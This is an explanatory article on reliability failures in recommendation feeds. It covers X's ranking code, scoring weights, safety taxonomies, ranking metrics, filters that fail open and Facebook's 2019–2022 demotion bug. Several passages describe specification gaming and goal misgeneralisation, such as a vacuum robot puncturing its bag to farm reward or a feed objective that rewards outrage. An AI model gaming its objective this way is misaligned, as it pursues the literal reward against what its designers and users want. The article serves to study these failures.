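# Reliability failures in consumer recommendation and ranking systems

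## How a recommendation feed is produced and how it can cause harm

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a particular user who has not asked for a specific one. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, and social media and video services use them to fill the feed a user scrolls through. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also reports their use in health care and education. The central operation is ranking, which orders candidate items by score to determine which appear first and which appear at all. A reliability failure occurs when the system shows, hides or orders items in a way its designers did not intend.

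Much of what outsiders know about how a large feed works internally comes from X (formerly Twitter), which published parts of its code in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, caution that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published, so the numbers from X are best read as a description of a design.

### From request to prediction

When a person opens the app, it requests a feed from the server. X opens by default to its algorithmic feed, called For You, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The server first fetches its data about the viewer, mainly the accounts they follow and their recent engagement (recorded actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares).

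The system next retrieves candidates, the items it will go on to score. The full catalogue may hold billions of items (Sun and Gai, 2025, *GRank*), and the system has very little time to narrow it down. An item that it misses at this stage can't be recommended, however well it would have scored. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 version of X's code, each request gathers about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the viewer follows and the rest from about 35 sources that search everything else. According to the notes published with X's newer code (X, 2026), this wider search uses one neural network to turn the viewer's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for every post. The system multiplies the viewer's list with each post's, position by position, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the largest totals.

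The server then looks up features, which are information about the item, its author or the viewer. *EASformer* (2026), a paper on industrial ranking, lists the viewer's past actions in chronological order, the item's attributes, fixed facts about the viewer, and statistics that relate the viewer to the item. The server fetches many features from separate services over the network. On X, these include the author's verification status and, if the operator enables the option, labels such as "spam" or "gore" from the company's language model, Grok.

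Filters remove items outright. X's first round of filters removes duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, posts containing muted words, and posts whose basic data failed to load. The 2025 version also removed posts older than 48 hours.

For each remaining candidate post, a model estimates the probability that the viewer will take each of several actions. X listed 15 such actions in May 2026, including replying, watching a video, blocking the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions. The model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so scores can be reused. A user who refreshes within three minutes may get posts from the same scored pool.

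### The scoring formula

The system now has to turn many probabilities into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum, which a multiplier may then reduce:

**score = m × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)**

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the operator gives that action. The multiplier m is 1 for an ordinary item and less than 1 for an item the operator wants to rank lower. Lowering an item this way without removing it is called demotion. The weighted sum is the ranking objective, the quantity the system is designed to maximise.

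In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish estimating p, a forecast that can be right or wrong, from choosing w, the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observes that platforms often revise that judgment. For instance, X's weight for a reply fell from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026.

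*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports other weights from that month: 20 for copying a post's link, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a weight of −234 for a report by the viewer. The table applies these five weights to four invented posts with invented probabilities.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Copied link | Report | Weighted sum | m | Score |
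|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.40 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 |
| Stranger's angry post about a politician | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.716 | 0.75 | 0.537 |
| Stranger's bicycle repair guide | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.75 | 0.390 |
| "Miracle cure" video from a followed account | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.983 | 0.25 | 0.246 |

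The angry post's sum is 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.005 − 234 × 0.001 = 0.716. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, which lowers this post's score to 0.537. The factor of 0.25 on the cure video is invented and represents a safety demotion.

So the viewer sees the angry post first, then the repair guide, the photo and the video. The photo is by far the most likely to be liked, but it comes third because likes have a low weight. The video would rank first, with a score of 0.983, if it had not been demoted. If the operator cut the weight of a copied link from 20 to 5, the repair guide would drop from second place to last, even though the viewer and the post were unchanged.

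Each weight in X's formula multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will like or report this post, not a count of past likes or reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is why a widely repeated claim, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is wrong. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. Demotions multiply a post's score by a fraction, which would raise a negative score, since a quarter of −0.4 is −0.1. X's code avoids this by first squeezing negative sums into a narrow band just above zero.

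Some operators train a model to combine predictions instead of setting the weights by hand. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, one model predicts likes, follows and comments, and a second model learns to combine these predictions into a score. *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company cannot directly observe whether a user was satisfied, so the second model learns from the first model's predictions, including their errors.

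### From score to screen

Some demotions are product choices unrelated to safety. X's August 2026 code lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. The 0.75 multiplier for strangers' posts is another example. X's code handles safety through labels. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 code, Grok's labels feed one of the multipliers and four filters, for gore, adult content, spam and violence. The whole Grok layer is off by default in the published code, which does not define what counts as "spam" or "low quality".

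After scoring posts, X filters them again. Under its visibility rules, it shows a post, puts it behind a warning screen or drops it, and the rules are stricter for posts from strangers than for posts from followed accounts. A post can therefore reach its author's followers and nobody else. The system selects 50 posts and displays 35, which leaves a margin for those it drops. At this stage it may also swap posts for variety, and it moves some so that advertisements appear next to suitable posts. *E2E-GRec* (2025) treats this last stage, re-ranking, as a standard part of industrial systems and lists its aims as diversity, fairness and revenue.

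Each showing of an item to a user is an exposure, also called an impression. The server logs exposures and the actions that follow them, and engineers use such logs to train later models, which is how feedback loops start. However, as Huang and colleagues note, there is no feedback on items the system never showed.

### A shop's list and a video feed

In its simplest form, a "bought together" list under a product needs no information about the viewer. The shop finds past orders that contain the product and counts what else those orders contain. Raw counts favour goods that sell with everything, so a better method compares them with each item's general popularity. Suppose 1,000 orders contain a certain camera. Of these, 320 also contain batteries and 300 a memory card, while batteries appear in 30% of all orders and memory cards in 2%. Batteries are hardly more common in the camera orders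 than in orders overall, but memory cards are fifteen times as common, so the memory card goes at the top of the list.

Shops also run personalised rankings, which look much more like a feed. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes a production system that uses a weighted sum of predicted engagement, predicted transactions and commercial value to narrow hundreds of candidates to tens. The weights can differ between requests. These rankings differ from feeds mostly in the action the model predicts. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) gives watch time, likes, purchase value and time spent playing as examples.

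Whether a system uses purchases or watch time as its signal affects how its errors show up. Buying something is fairly deliberate, and a shopper with no use for a recommended memory card ignores it. Many video feeds start the next clip automatically, so the seconds before the viewer reacts can count as watch time. However, a shop's list can place together two products that are harmless on their own but dangerous when combined.

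### Ranking as an automated decision

Each of these orderings is an automated decision in the ordinary sense, though some legal definitions are narrower. Software picks one of many possible arrangements for a person or product page and displays it without anyone's approval. People choose the weights, filters and thresholds, but nobody decides that a particular viewer will see an angry post at a particular time.

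Large services show too many posts for people to check each one. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A service with 45 million users, each loading a 35-post feed once a day, would show posts about 1.6 billion times daily. Checking each post for one second every time it was shown would take about 55,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A fault that affected one in a million of these showings would still occur nearly 1,600 times a day.

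Some of the people who use these feeds are children. The Act requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Bekavac and Mayer note that it lists effects on minors as one of those risks and the design of recommender systems as one of the causes. In the United States, DiResta and Kramer (2026) report in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced almost all of the state attorneys general.

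Other viewers are in distress, and the formula itself is part of the concern because none of the 15 actions on X's May 2026 list distinguishes a person who lingers on a post out of interest from one who lingers because it is upsetting. In a study described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Ziv Epstein and co-authors found that X's feed put engagement above all else.

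One objection to all this is that a recommendation is only a suggestion. The user can scroll past an unwelcome post in a second or two, and the person who made it seems like the proper one to blame. Some experimental evidence also supports the view that feeds matter less than people fear. Li and Gao cite work by Nyhan and colleagues on Facebook, in which less exposure to like-minded content did not measurably change users' attitudes.

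The same review also cites contrary results. In a field experiment, Levy found that news exposure through a feed algorithm affected hostility between political camps, and Adomavicius and colleagues found that recommendations shift people's ratings towards the system's predictions. A null result about attitudes is also little evidence about whether a few users suffer rare and severe harm, because such harm would barely change an average.

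The point about authorship applies to the content of the posts but not to their order. Four people wrote the four posts in the example, and none of them put the angry one on top. The point also weakens as language models take over parts of the work, because Wang and colleagues count hallucinated recommendations among the new risks, and no outside author made those. The low-stakes view is persuasive for one list and one adult reader, but much less so for a rule that runs millions of times a day and cannot distinguish between different readers.

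This process can fail when data go missing or arrive with errors between stages. Unfamiliar or manipulated input can mislead a prediction, which is a robustness problem, and the weights can reward something the operator did not want, which is a specification problem. One day's ranking can also distort the logs used to train the next model. Weak monitoring, an assurance problem, lets any of these faults continue unnoticed.

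## What counts as a robustness failure in ranking

AI safety and recommender research define robustness failures differently. In AI safety, a robustness failure is unsafe behaviour caused by something in the system's environment or inputs. In recommender research, it is a loss of ranking quality when the data are disturbed, whether or not anyone is harmed. A feed can fail under one definition and pass under the other, so it matters which definition a study or incident record uses.

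### Specification, robustness and assurance

The AI safety definition of robustness comes from a post that Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published on 27 September 2018. The post divided technical safety work into specification, robustness and assurance. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, quotes its aim of providing "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research".

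Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate the division between specification, robustness and assurance. A robot rewarded for collecting dirt may learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification problem. If it breaks a vase because its training data contained nothing fragile, that is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand what the robot is doing and switch it off safely.

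Earlier work used "robustness" more broadly. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) divided robustness research into four areas that together covered almost everything that could go wrong: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security, and control.

Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) used a sharper test in a set of small simulated worlds. Each world had a reward that the software agent could observe and a hidden score for the behaviour the designers wanted. They classed bad behaviour as a robustness problem if the reward and the score matched, and as a specification problem if they differed. In a feed, the observed reward would be the engagement that the ranking objective counts. The hidden score would be whatever the operator wanted the feed to do for people, but operators rarely write that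 down in a computable form, which is a large part of why real cases are hard to classify.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University took up the 2018 division. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* cites the DeepMind post as one origin of its own categories. CSET also built the division into its first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of incidents compiled mostly from news reports. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page words the three labels as follows:

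- Specification: "the system's behavior did not align with the true intentions of its designer", operator or others.
- Robustness: the system behaved unsafely because of "features or changes in its environment" or because of the inputs it was given.
- Assurance: "the system could not be adequately monitored or controlled during operation".

These labels describe causes, and one incident can have several. The overlap matters more when sorting incidents than when sorting research. The wording for specification is especially broad, because a software bug, a successful attack and a badly chosen objective all produce behaviour that the designer did not intend. For ranking, it is more useful to define a specification failure narrowly, as behaviour that follows the rules or objective as built but isn't what the designer or operator wanted.

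Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, define three terms that fit this narrower reading. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the stand-in that engineers build, and the revealed specification is what the system does in use. For a feed, the ideal might be posts that people are glad to have seen, the design is the weighted sum of predicted actions, and the revealed specification is the order on the screen. A mismatch between the ideal and the design is a specification failure in the narrow sense. If the design is sound but the order on the screen departs from it, investigators should look at the software, the inputs and what the model learned.

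Assurance has the least settled meaning of the three. CSET's introduction to AI safety describes it as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, which is narrower than monitoring and control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and warns that authors define such terms in ways that are not equivalent. The report covers general-purpose AI, so its glossary is evidence of current usage and not a standard for feeds.

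### Attack, noise and shift

Wang and colleagues define robustness in recommender systems as the ability to give consistent and reliable recommendations under perturbations and uncertainty, and they divide it by the kind of problem in the data. Attack robustness is resistance to deliberate manipulation, such as registering many fake accounts to promote a product. Noise robustness is tolerance of accidental errors in the data. Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability to handle distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Such shifts occur when tastes change, items gain or lose popularity, or outside events alter what people look for.

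Accidental clicks are one example of noise. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives another, a gift that reflects the recipient's taste instead of the buyer's. The purchase record is accurate, but a model that treats the gift as evidence of the buyer's taste will infer the wrong preferences.

Recommenders are unusually vulnerable to such problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Robust Recommendation* that collaborative filtering predicts one person's preferences from the behaviour of many others, so anyone's actions can affect what other people see. The method also has no natural way to tell a fake account from a real one.

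The surveys disagree about what else robustness covers. Cheng and colleagues include sparse and imbalanced data. Zhang and colleagues take robustness to mean stable recommendations when part of the data is damaged, so they leave out papers that deal only with bias or sparsity. They also cover only disturbances of the training data, on the grounds that some collaborative filtering methods can't handle a new user or item until engineers update the model.

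*Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a 2025 survey of search ranking by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, has the opposite restriction. It covers only disturbances that arrive after training, such as pages that their owners have altered to rank higher. A method that resists fake accounts in the training logs may therefore do nothing about a post doctored after training, though papers on both problems use the word "robustness".

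### Measuring a change in a ranking

Before researchers can say how far a ranking has deteriorated, they need a number for how good it was. One common choice is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each item has a relevance grade, which may come from human judges or from recorded behaviour. The discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of the first K places is the sum of the grades, each divided by a logarithm that grows with the item's position:

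**DCG@K = rel₁ / log₂(2) + rel₂ / log₂(3) + … + rel_K / log₂(K + 1)**

The divisors for the first three places are 1, 1.585 and 2, so an item in third place counts half as much as it would in first. NDCG is the list's DCG divided by the highest DCG any ordering could reach for that user, so a perfect list has an NDCG of 1.

Suppose items A, B and C have relevance 3, 2 and 1. In that order the DCG is 3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.762, which is the highest possible, so NDCG at 3 is 1. If a fault then puts item D, with relevance 0, in third place and pushes C to fourth, the DCG falls to 4.262 and NDCG to 4.262 / 4.762 = 0.895.

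This figure depends on the version of the formula and the source of the ideal list. Another widely used version replaces each grade with 2^grade − 1 and gives 0.947 for the same fault. The source of the ideal list matters even more. If the retrieval stage lost C and an engineer builds the ideal list only from the remaining candidates, A, B, D is the best available order and NDCG stays at 1.

Kendall's tau needs no relevance grades. It compares two orderings of the same items, pair by pair:

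**tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs**

Tau is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for an ordering and its exact reverse. Four items make six pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and leaves the other five unchanged, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.667.

The table compares several faults. The harm figure is a measure invented for this example. It gives a dangerous item a harm grade of 1 and any other item a grade of 0, then discounts the grades by position as DCG does.

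| Order of the four items | NDCG at 3 | Kendall's tau | Harm at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (no fault) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.922 | 0.667 | 0 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.973 | 0.667 | 0 |
| A, B, D, C, with D dull | 0.895 | 0.667 | 0 |
| A, B, D, C, with D dangerous | 0.895 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Tau is the same for every fault because it doesn't depend on where in the list the swap happened. It does depend on which items the researcher compares. If the researcher compares only the items that are in the top three both before and after the fault, just A and B remain, and tau is 1 even though C was replaced.

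With a measure in hand, robustness has a simple formal statement. Let R(x) be the measure averaged over all users when the system has inputs x, and let δ be a perturbation of those inputs:

**change(δ) = | R(x) − R(x + δ) |**

Zhang and colleagues call a recommender robust if this change stays within a chosen tolerance for every perturbation up to a given size, such as 100 fake accounts. This is a worst-case definition, since the system fails if even one set of 100 accounts pushes the change past the tolerance. An average-case definition would instead use the mean change over many random perturbations. The mean is suitable for measuring the effect of accidents, but the worst case is more suitable for attacks because attackers pick the perturbation that does the most damage. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial noise hurt a recommender more than random noise did.

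Liu and colleagues give a similar definition for search, based on how the same model performs on its original test data and on new data. They count only the top K results because users rarely look further, and they note that how much change is acceptable depends on the application.

Both definitions average over users or queries before they compare, so they can miss a severe failure that affects only a few people. Suppose 1,000 users all have an NDCG of 1 until a fault cuts one user's score to 0. The average falls by 0.001, which is within almost any tolerance. Liu and colleagues have a separate condition for uneven performance, which limits the variance of scores across individual queries, but the variance in this example is also about 0.001. Detecting the fall from 1 to 0 would require recording the worst-off user's score.

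The definitions also need a starting value to mean anything. A shop that shows everyone the same list, whatever the inputs, has a change of zero under every perturbation, so it passes even if the list is useless.

### Why accuracy needs a separate measure of harm

In the worked example, NDCG is 0.895 whether D is a dull advertisement or a video recommending a poisonous remedy. An operator could try to fix this by giving dangerous items a negative grade. With a grade of −1 for D, DCG is 3.762 and NDCG is 0.790.

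That repair works only if somebody has already identified D as dangerous. If engineers infer relevance from clicks or watch time, a "miracle cure" video that people watch to the end gets a high grade, and moving it up the list can raise NDCG. Even with correct grades, better placement of harmless items can offset the presence of a harmful one in a single score.

Research on fairness has run into the same difficulty. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) studies how to judge relevance together with fairness, meaning how evenly a system shares exposure among items. In one example, model A has the highest plain average of the two scores, at 0.55 compared with 0.5 for model C. But C is much closer to the best attainable balance, at a distance of 0.376 compared with 0.582 for A. Rampisela and colleagues point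 out that the two kinds of score often have different scales and that a combined score is hard to interpret.

Harm is easier to score than fairness in one respect, because reviewers can grade harm item by item, whereas fairness usually describes the whole pattern of exposure across users and items. Rampisela and colleagues cite an extension of NDCG that does something similar for credibility. A separate harm score is still safer for rare and severe outcomes, since a score that combines harm with relevance has to set how much extra relevance would make up for a poisoning. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, distinguishes staying reliable from not causing harm and states that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

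### Three invented cases

The first case is a demotion that silently stops working. In the earlier feed example, only a safety multiplier kept the cure video in last place. Suppose the service that supplies the safety label times out, and the ranking code treats a missing label as a clean one. The multiplier becomes 1 and the video goes to the top of the feed.

This is a robustness failure under the CSETv0 wording, because the ranker behaved unsafely after its inputs changed. Whether the cause is external depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. It treats a component's failure to deliver correct service as an external fault for the next component. The lost label is therefore an external fault for the ranker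 but an internal one for the feed as a whole.

The system's checks also raise no warning. Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure, and in CSET's terms the operator has an assurance failure as well. By the recommender definition, however, it is doubtful that anything has failed. Nobody attacked the system, the behaviour data are no noisier than before, and NDCG computed from clicks may even improve.

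If an operator gives replies a high weight and angry posts attract replies, the objective rewards outrage and the feed fills with anger, even when the code and inputs are in order. This is a specification failure, and an example of what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner's example is engagement ranking at Facebook and YouTube. They suppose that the ideal was to maximise engagement without radicalising some users, but the design included only engagement.

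The same feed could also result from goal misgeneralisation, which Google DeepMind (2022) describes as a system trained with a correct specification competently pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions. For example, an operator might train its ranker on survey answers about which posts were worth reading. In a quiet year, posts with long reply threads get good answers, so the model learns to favour long threads. During an election, long threads are mostly quarrels, but the model still promotes them. The objective was sound in this case, but the pattern the model had learned stopped matching it when the distribution shifted. A user would see the same angry feed either way, and no outsider could tell which failure had occurred without knowing how the operator trained the model.

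The last case is an upload disguised to pass a filter. The operator blocks copies of a banned video, and someone mirrors the picture so that the filter no longer recognises it. This counts as a robustness failure for CSET, which includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Under the 2016 agenda, it would have counted as a security problem. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition does not cover it because the disguise doesn't change the training data, although their survey recognises disturbances during use as a separate problem.

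A specification label is defensible too. If the engineers' rule was "block exact copies" and the operator wanted "block this video", the filter did what they built it to do. Avižienis and colleagues explain why both labels fit. An external fault can do harm only where the system already has an internal weakness, which they call a vulnerability, so a successful attack always has at least two causes. Investigators will probably recommend stricter checks on accounts if they name the attacker as the cause, or better matching if they name the weakness.

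One way to choose a failure's main category is to ask whether the harm would have happened with ordinary inputs. The safeguards would have worked if the label service had answered or the uploader had posted the video unaltered, so robustness is the better category for both failures. The outrage objective causes harm even with ordinary posts, so robustness is not its main category under this test. But the test doesn't distinguish a bad objective from a software bug. If an engineer deletes the safety multiplier by mistake, the harm also happens with ordinary inputs, even though the objective was not at fault. The 2016 agenda called this kind of problem verification, and the three-part division has no clear place for it.

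### Unintended harm and tolerated harm

The three labels do not distinguish harms the operator failed to foresee from harms it foresaw and accepted. Rudner and Toner observe that a system with a well-specified objective can still do damage if its designer is malicious or indifferent. On a strict reading, if the operator of the outrage feed does not care about the anger, the feed's objective matches the operator's intentions and there is no specification failure, even though users see the same posts.

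A deliberate choice can still have results that nobody foresaw. Avižienis and colleagues have a category for faults caused by deliberate decisions made without malice, often as trade-offs for performance or economic reasons. They add that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably. For example, someone who deliberately raises the weight on replies in a ranking system may still be surprised by the resulting feed.

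The AI Incident Database handles this with a separate field for the probable level of intent. Under CSET's definitions, an incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system very probably acted more or less as at least one of the people or organisations responsible for it expected. It is an accident if the harm very probably arose from the system acting in an unexpected way, and unclear if the evidence is too thin or contradictory. The field is useful, but it does not distinguish an operator who wanted a harm from one who predicted and regretted it. It also records whether the system's behaviour was expected, not whether the harm was. For example, a ranker that maximises replies does what its engineers expect even when none of them has thought about the consequences.

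When classifying ranking failures, it helps to distinguish unforeseen, tolerated and intended harm, and to date the judgment, because the status can change. Suppose the operator raises the weight on replies in January, and in March its own study links the change to abuse. The harm was unforeseen in January, but if the weight is still in place in June, the operator is tolerating it. Harm from a broken demotion likewise becomes tolerated once an engineer has read the alert and closed it without a repair. The evidence for these judgments is in internal studies, alerts and the minutes of launch meetings, which news reports seldom contain, so an outside annotator will often have to choose "unclear".

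An operator that tolerates some harm is not always negligent. A filter strict enough to catch every disguised video would also remove many innocent ones, and any threshold the operator picks will let some bad uploads through. It is harder to judge whether the operator knew roughly how many got through and how much harm they did, and whether a better setting was reasonably available.

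## Software and data faults in the ranking pipeline

Ordinary faults in software and data can go unnoticed for months, and an operator can't weigh the harm they cause until it finds them. When a label is lost or a filter is skipped, the app keeps running and the server still returns a full list of posts, each of which looks like something a working system might have chosen.

### A demotion that goes missing

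Suppose post A scores 10 and post B scores 7, and the operator multiplies A's score by 0.5 because fact-checkers have rated it false. A's score drops to 5, so it ranks below B. If the factor fails to arrive and the code defaults to 1, A keeps its score of 10 and ranks above B.

A default of 1 is a natural choice, since most posts have no demotion. A stricter default would help in some outages but not in others:

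| Factors the server receives | Default | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | not needed | 5 | 7 | B |
| Only B's | 1 | 10 | 7 | A |
| Only B's | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | B |
| Neither | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | A |

In the last row, the whole label service is down, so every post gets the same default factor. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged, so no single default can restore the demotion. A strict default also halves the score of any post that should not be demoted but whose factor is lost. The server could instead reuse the last factor it received for each post, which may be out of date but is usually right, or show only posts from followed accounts until the service recovers.

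A fault that cancels a demotion tends to do more damage than a random error in a score, because operators mostly demote posts that would otherwise do well. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) quotes a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

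In X's published code, a failed scoring step could distort the ranking without stopping the pipeline. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, codepointer's walk-through of the January 2026 version, describes four scoring steps that run in sequence. The last step multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a factor, which is 0.7 in the walk-through's example. According to Mintlify's *Candidate Pipeline Framework*, third-party documentation of the code, the pipeline logs an error and continues when a scoring step fails. If the last step failed, these posts would presumably keep their full scores. A stranger's post with a score of 0.9 would then rank above a followed account's post with a score of 0.7, although the multiplier should have lowered the stranger's score to 0.63.

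### Filters that fail open

A filter fails open if an error makes it let everything through, and fails closed if an error makes it block everything. X's code does both. The filter code reproduced on Mintlify copies the list of candidates before each filter runs and restores the copy if the filter returns an error. The documentation describes this as "safe", because a bug in one filter can't remove every post. Failing open is reasonable for a filter that removes duplicates, but harder to defend for one that removes gore.

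The final safety filter can also let posts through without any error of its own. It drops a post if the safety result attached by an earlier step calls for that, but keeps any post that has no result. The filter therefore treats a post that the safety service never checked the same as one that the service found safe.

A precaution in the step that attaches the results could make this worse. If a service returns the wrong number of answers, the pipeline discards all of them, because it could otherwise attach a label to the wrong post. A single missing answer could therefore leave a whole batch of posts without safety results.

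X's age filter, by contrast, fails closed. If it cannot determine a post's age, it treats the post as too old and removes it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives another example, in which X drops a reply if the post it answers did not load.

Block lists carry a similar risk. If a viewer's list fails to load and the code substitutes an empty one, the filter lets every author through, as it would for someone who has blocked nobody. The viewer may then see posts from someone they blocked for harassment. Twitter's 2023 code (Hugging Face hosts a copy) used this kind of default when filtering out posts the viewer had already seen. If the record of seen posts was missing, the code used an empty set and removed nothing, which at worst meant a few repeated posts.

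Engineers can also switch X's filters on or off for particular requests, for instance during an experiment. A wrong setting would leave a filter off without an error message, because the software would be running as configured.

This describes how the published code would behave and is not evidence that X has had such a failure. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls the release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*.

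### Differences between training and live data

A model can also go wrong even when it receives every feature value. Engineers often use one program to prepare training data from old logs in bulk and another to prepare live data in a fraction of a second. If the two programs calculate a feature differently, its live values won't mean the same thing as the values the model learned from. Engineers call this training-serving skew.

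A video service might record clip length in seconds in its training data, from which the model learns that viewers usually finish clips of under ten seconds. If a team then rewrites the live service and sends the length in minutes, a nine-minute lecture arrives as a 9, and the model predicts that almost everyone will watch it to the end. Nine is a valid length, so the software accepts it. The usual test on old logs won't show the problem either, since those logs still hold seconds.

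Timing can cause the same problem. In an example from codepointer, a post has 100 likes an hour after publication and 500 after three hours. If a training program attaches the later count to a record of the post being shown in the first hour, the model learns from information it will not have when it ranks a new post, and it will look more accurate in tests than it is in use.

Google engineers wrote the classic accounts of these problems in the 2010s. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes how machine learning systems come to depend on each other without anyone planning it. A model may use a signal from another team, which may improve the signal for its own purposes without knowing who else relies on it. Because a model mixes all its inputs, a change to one can alter the effect of the others, which the paper sums up as "changing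 anything changes everything". One remedy it proposes is to keep using a frozen copy of a signal until engineers have checked the new version.

*Rules of Machine Learning*, a Google guide by Martin Zinkevich, describes a data table behind the Google Play app store that went six months without an update. The store kept working during that time, but less well than it could have. Refreshing the table raised the rate at which people installed apps by 2%, more than many deliberate improvements achieve.

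Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) describe one such fault in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. A change to the live code makes a request to another service fail, and the code fills in −1 for one feature. The model keeps making predictions, but they are worse for the affected cases. The live data are later used for training, so the next model learns from the −1s too. To catch such faults, they check the data as strictly as the code. Engineers specify which values each feature may take, and software checks every new batch against that specification and compares the live data with the training data.

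A comparison of typical lengths would catch the nine-minute lecture because the average would suddenly fall by a factor of 60, whereas a rule that lengths must be positive would miss it. Rare faults are harder to detect this way, since losing one safety label in a thousand barely changes the overall distribution. The more direct repair is to give "not checked" its own value, so that the code can't confuse it with "clean".

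Much of this advice has become normal practice. Engineers often save the feature values the live model used and train the next model on them. Many companies have a feature store, a shared service that supplies the same calculated values for training and live use. Both reduce skew, but someone still has to decide what the ranker does when a value doesn't arrive. X's 2026 framework mostly logs the problem and continues.

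### Facebook's ranking failure, 2019 to 2022

The best-documented incident became public on 31 March 2022, when The Verge published details of an internal Facebook report on a "massive ranking failure". Facebook's engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed in October 2021. The system was spreading posts it should have demoted, from accounts that Facebook's outside fact-checkers had judged to be repeat sharers of misinformation. Views of those accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

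The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They found that Facebook had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which it had recently promised to stop recommending because of the invasion of Ukraine. According to the internal documents, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Facebook gave the incident its second-highest level of urgency, reserving the highest for emergencies such as a global outage.

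Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Facebook's parent company Meta, confirmed that the cause was a software bug. He told The Verge that Meta had found "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and did not affect content that qualified for deletion. Osborne also said, without giving supporting data, that only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for promotion or demotion (Carpenter, 2022, *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*).

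According to the internal report, the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This probably means the demotions were unreliable for up to half of views, not that half of the posts people saw were harmful. On that reading, the report and Meta's reply can both be right. Suppose 1,000 of every million views are of posts that Facebook should demote. A 30% rise adds 300 views, raising their share from 0.1% to 0.13%. Meta could fairly call that a small change in an overall metric, but on a service that shows 1.6 billion posts a day, it would mean 480,000 extra views of such posts daily.

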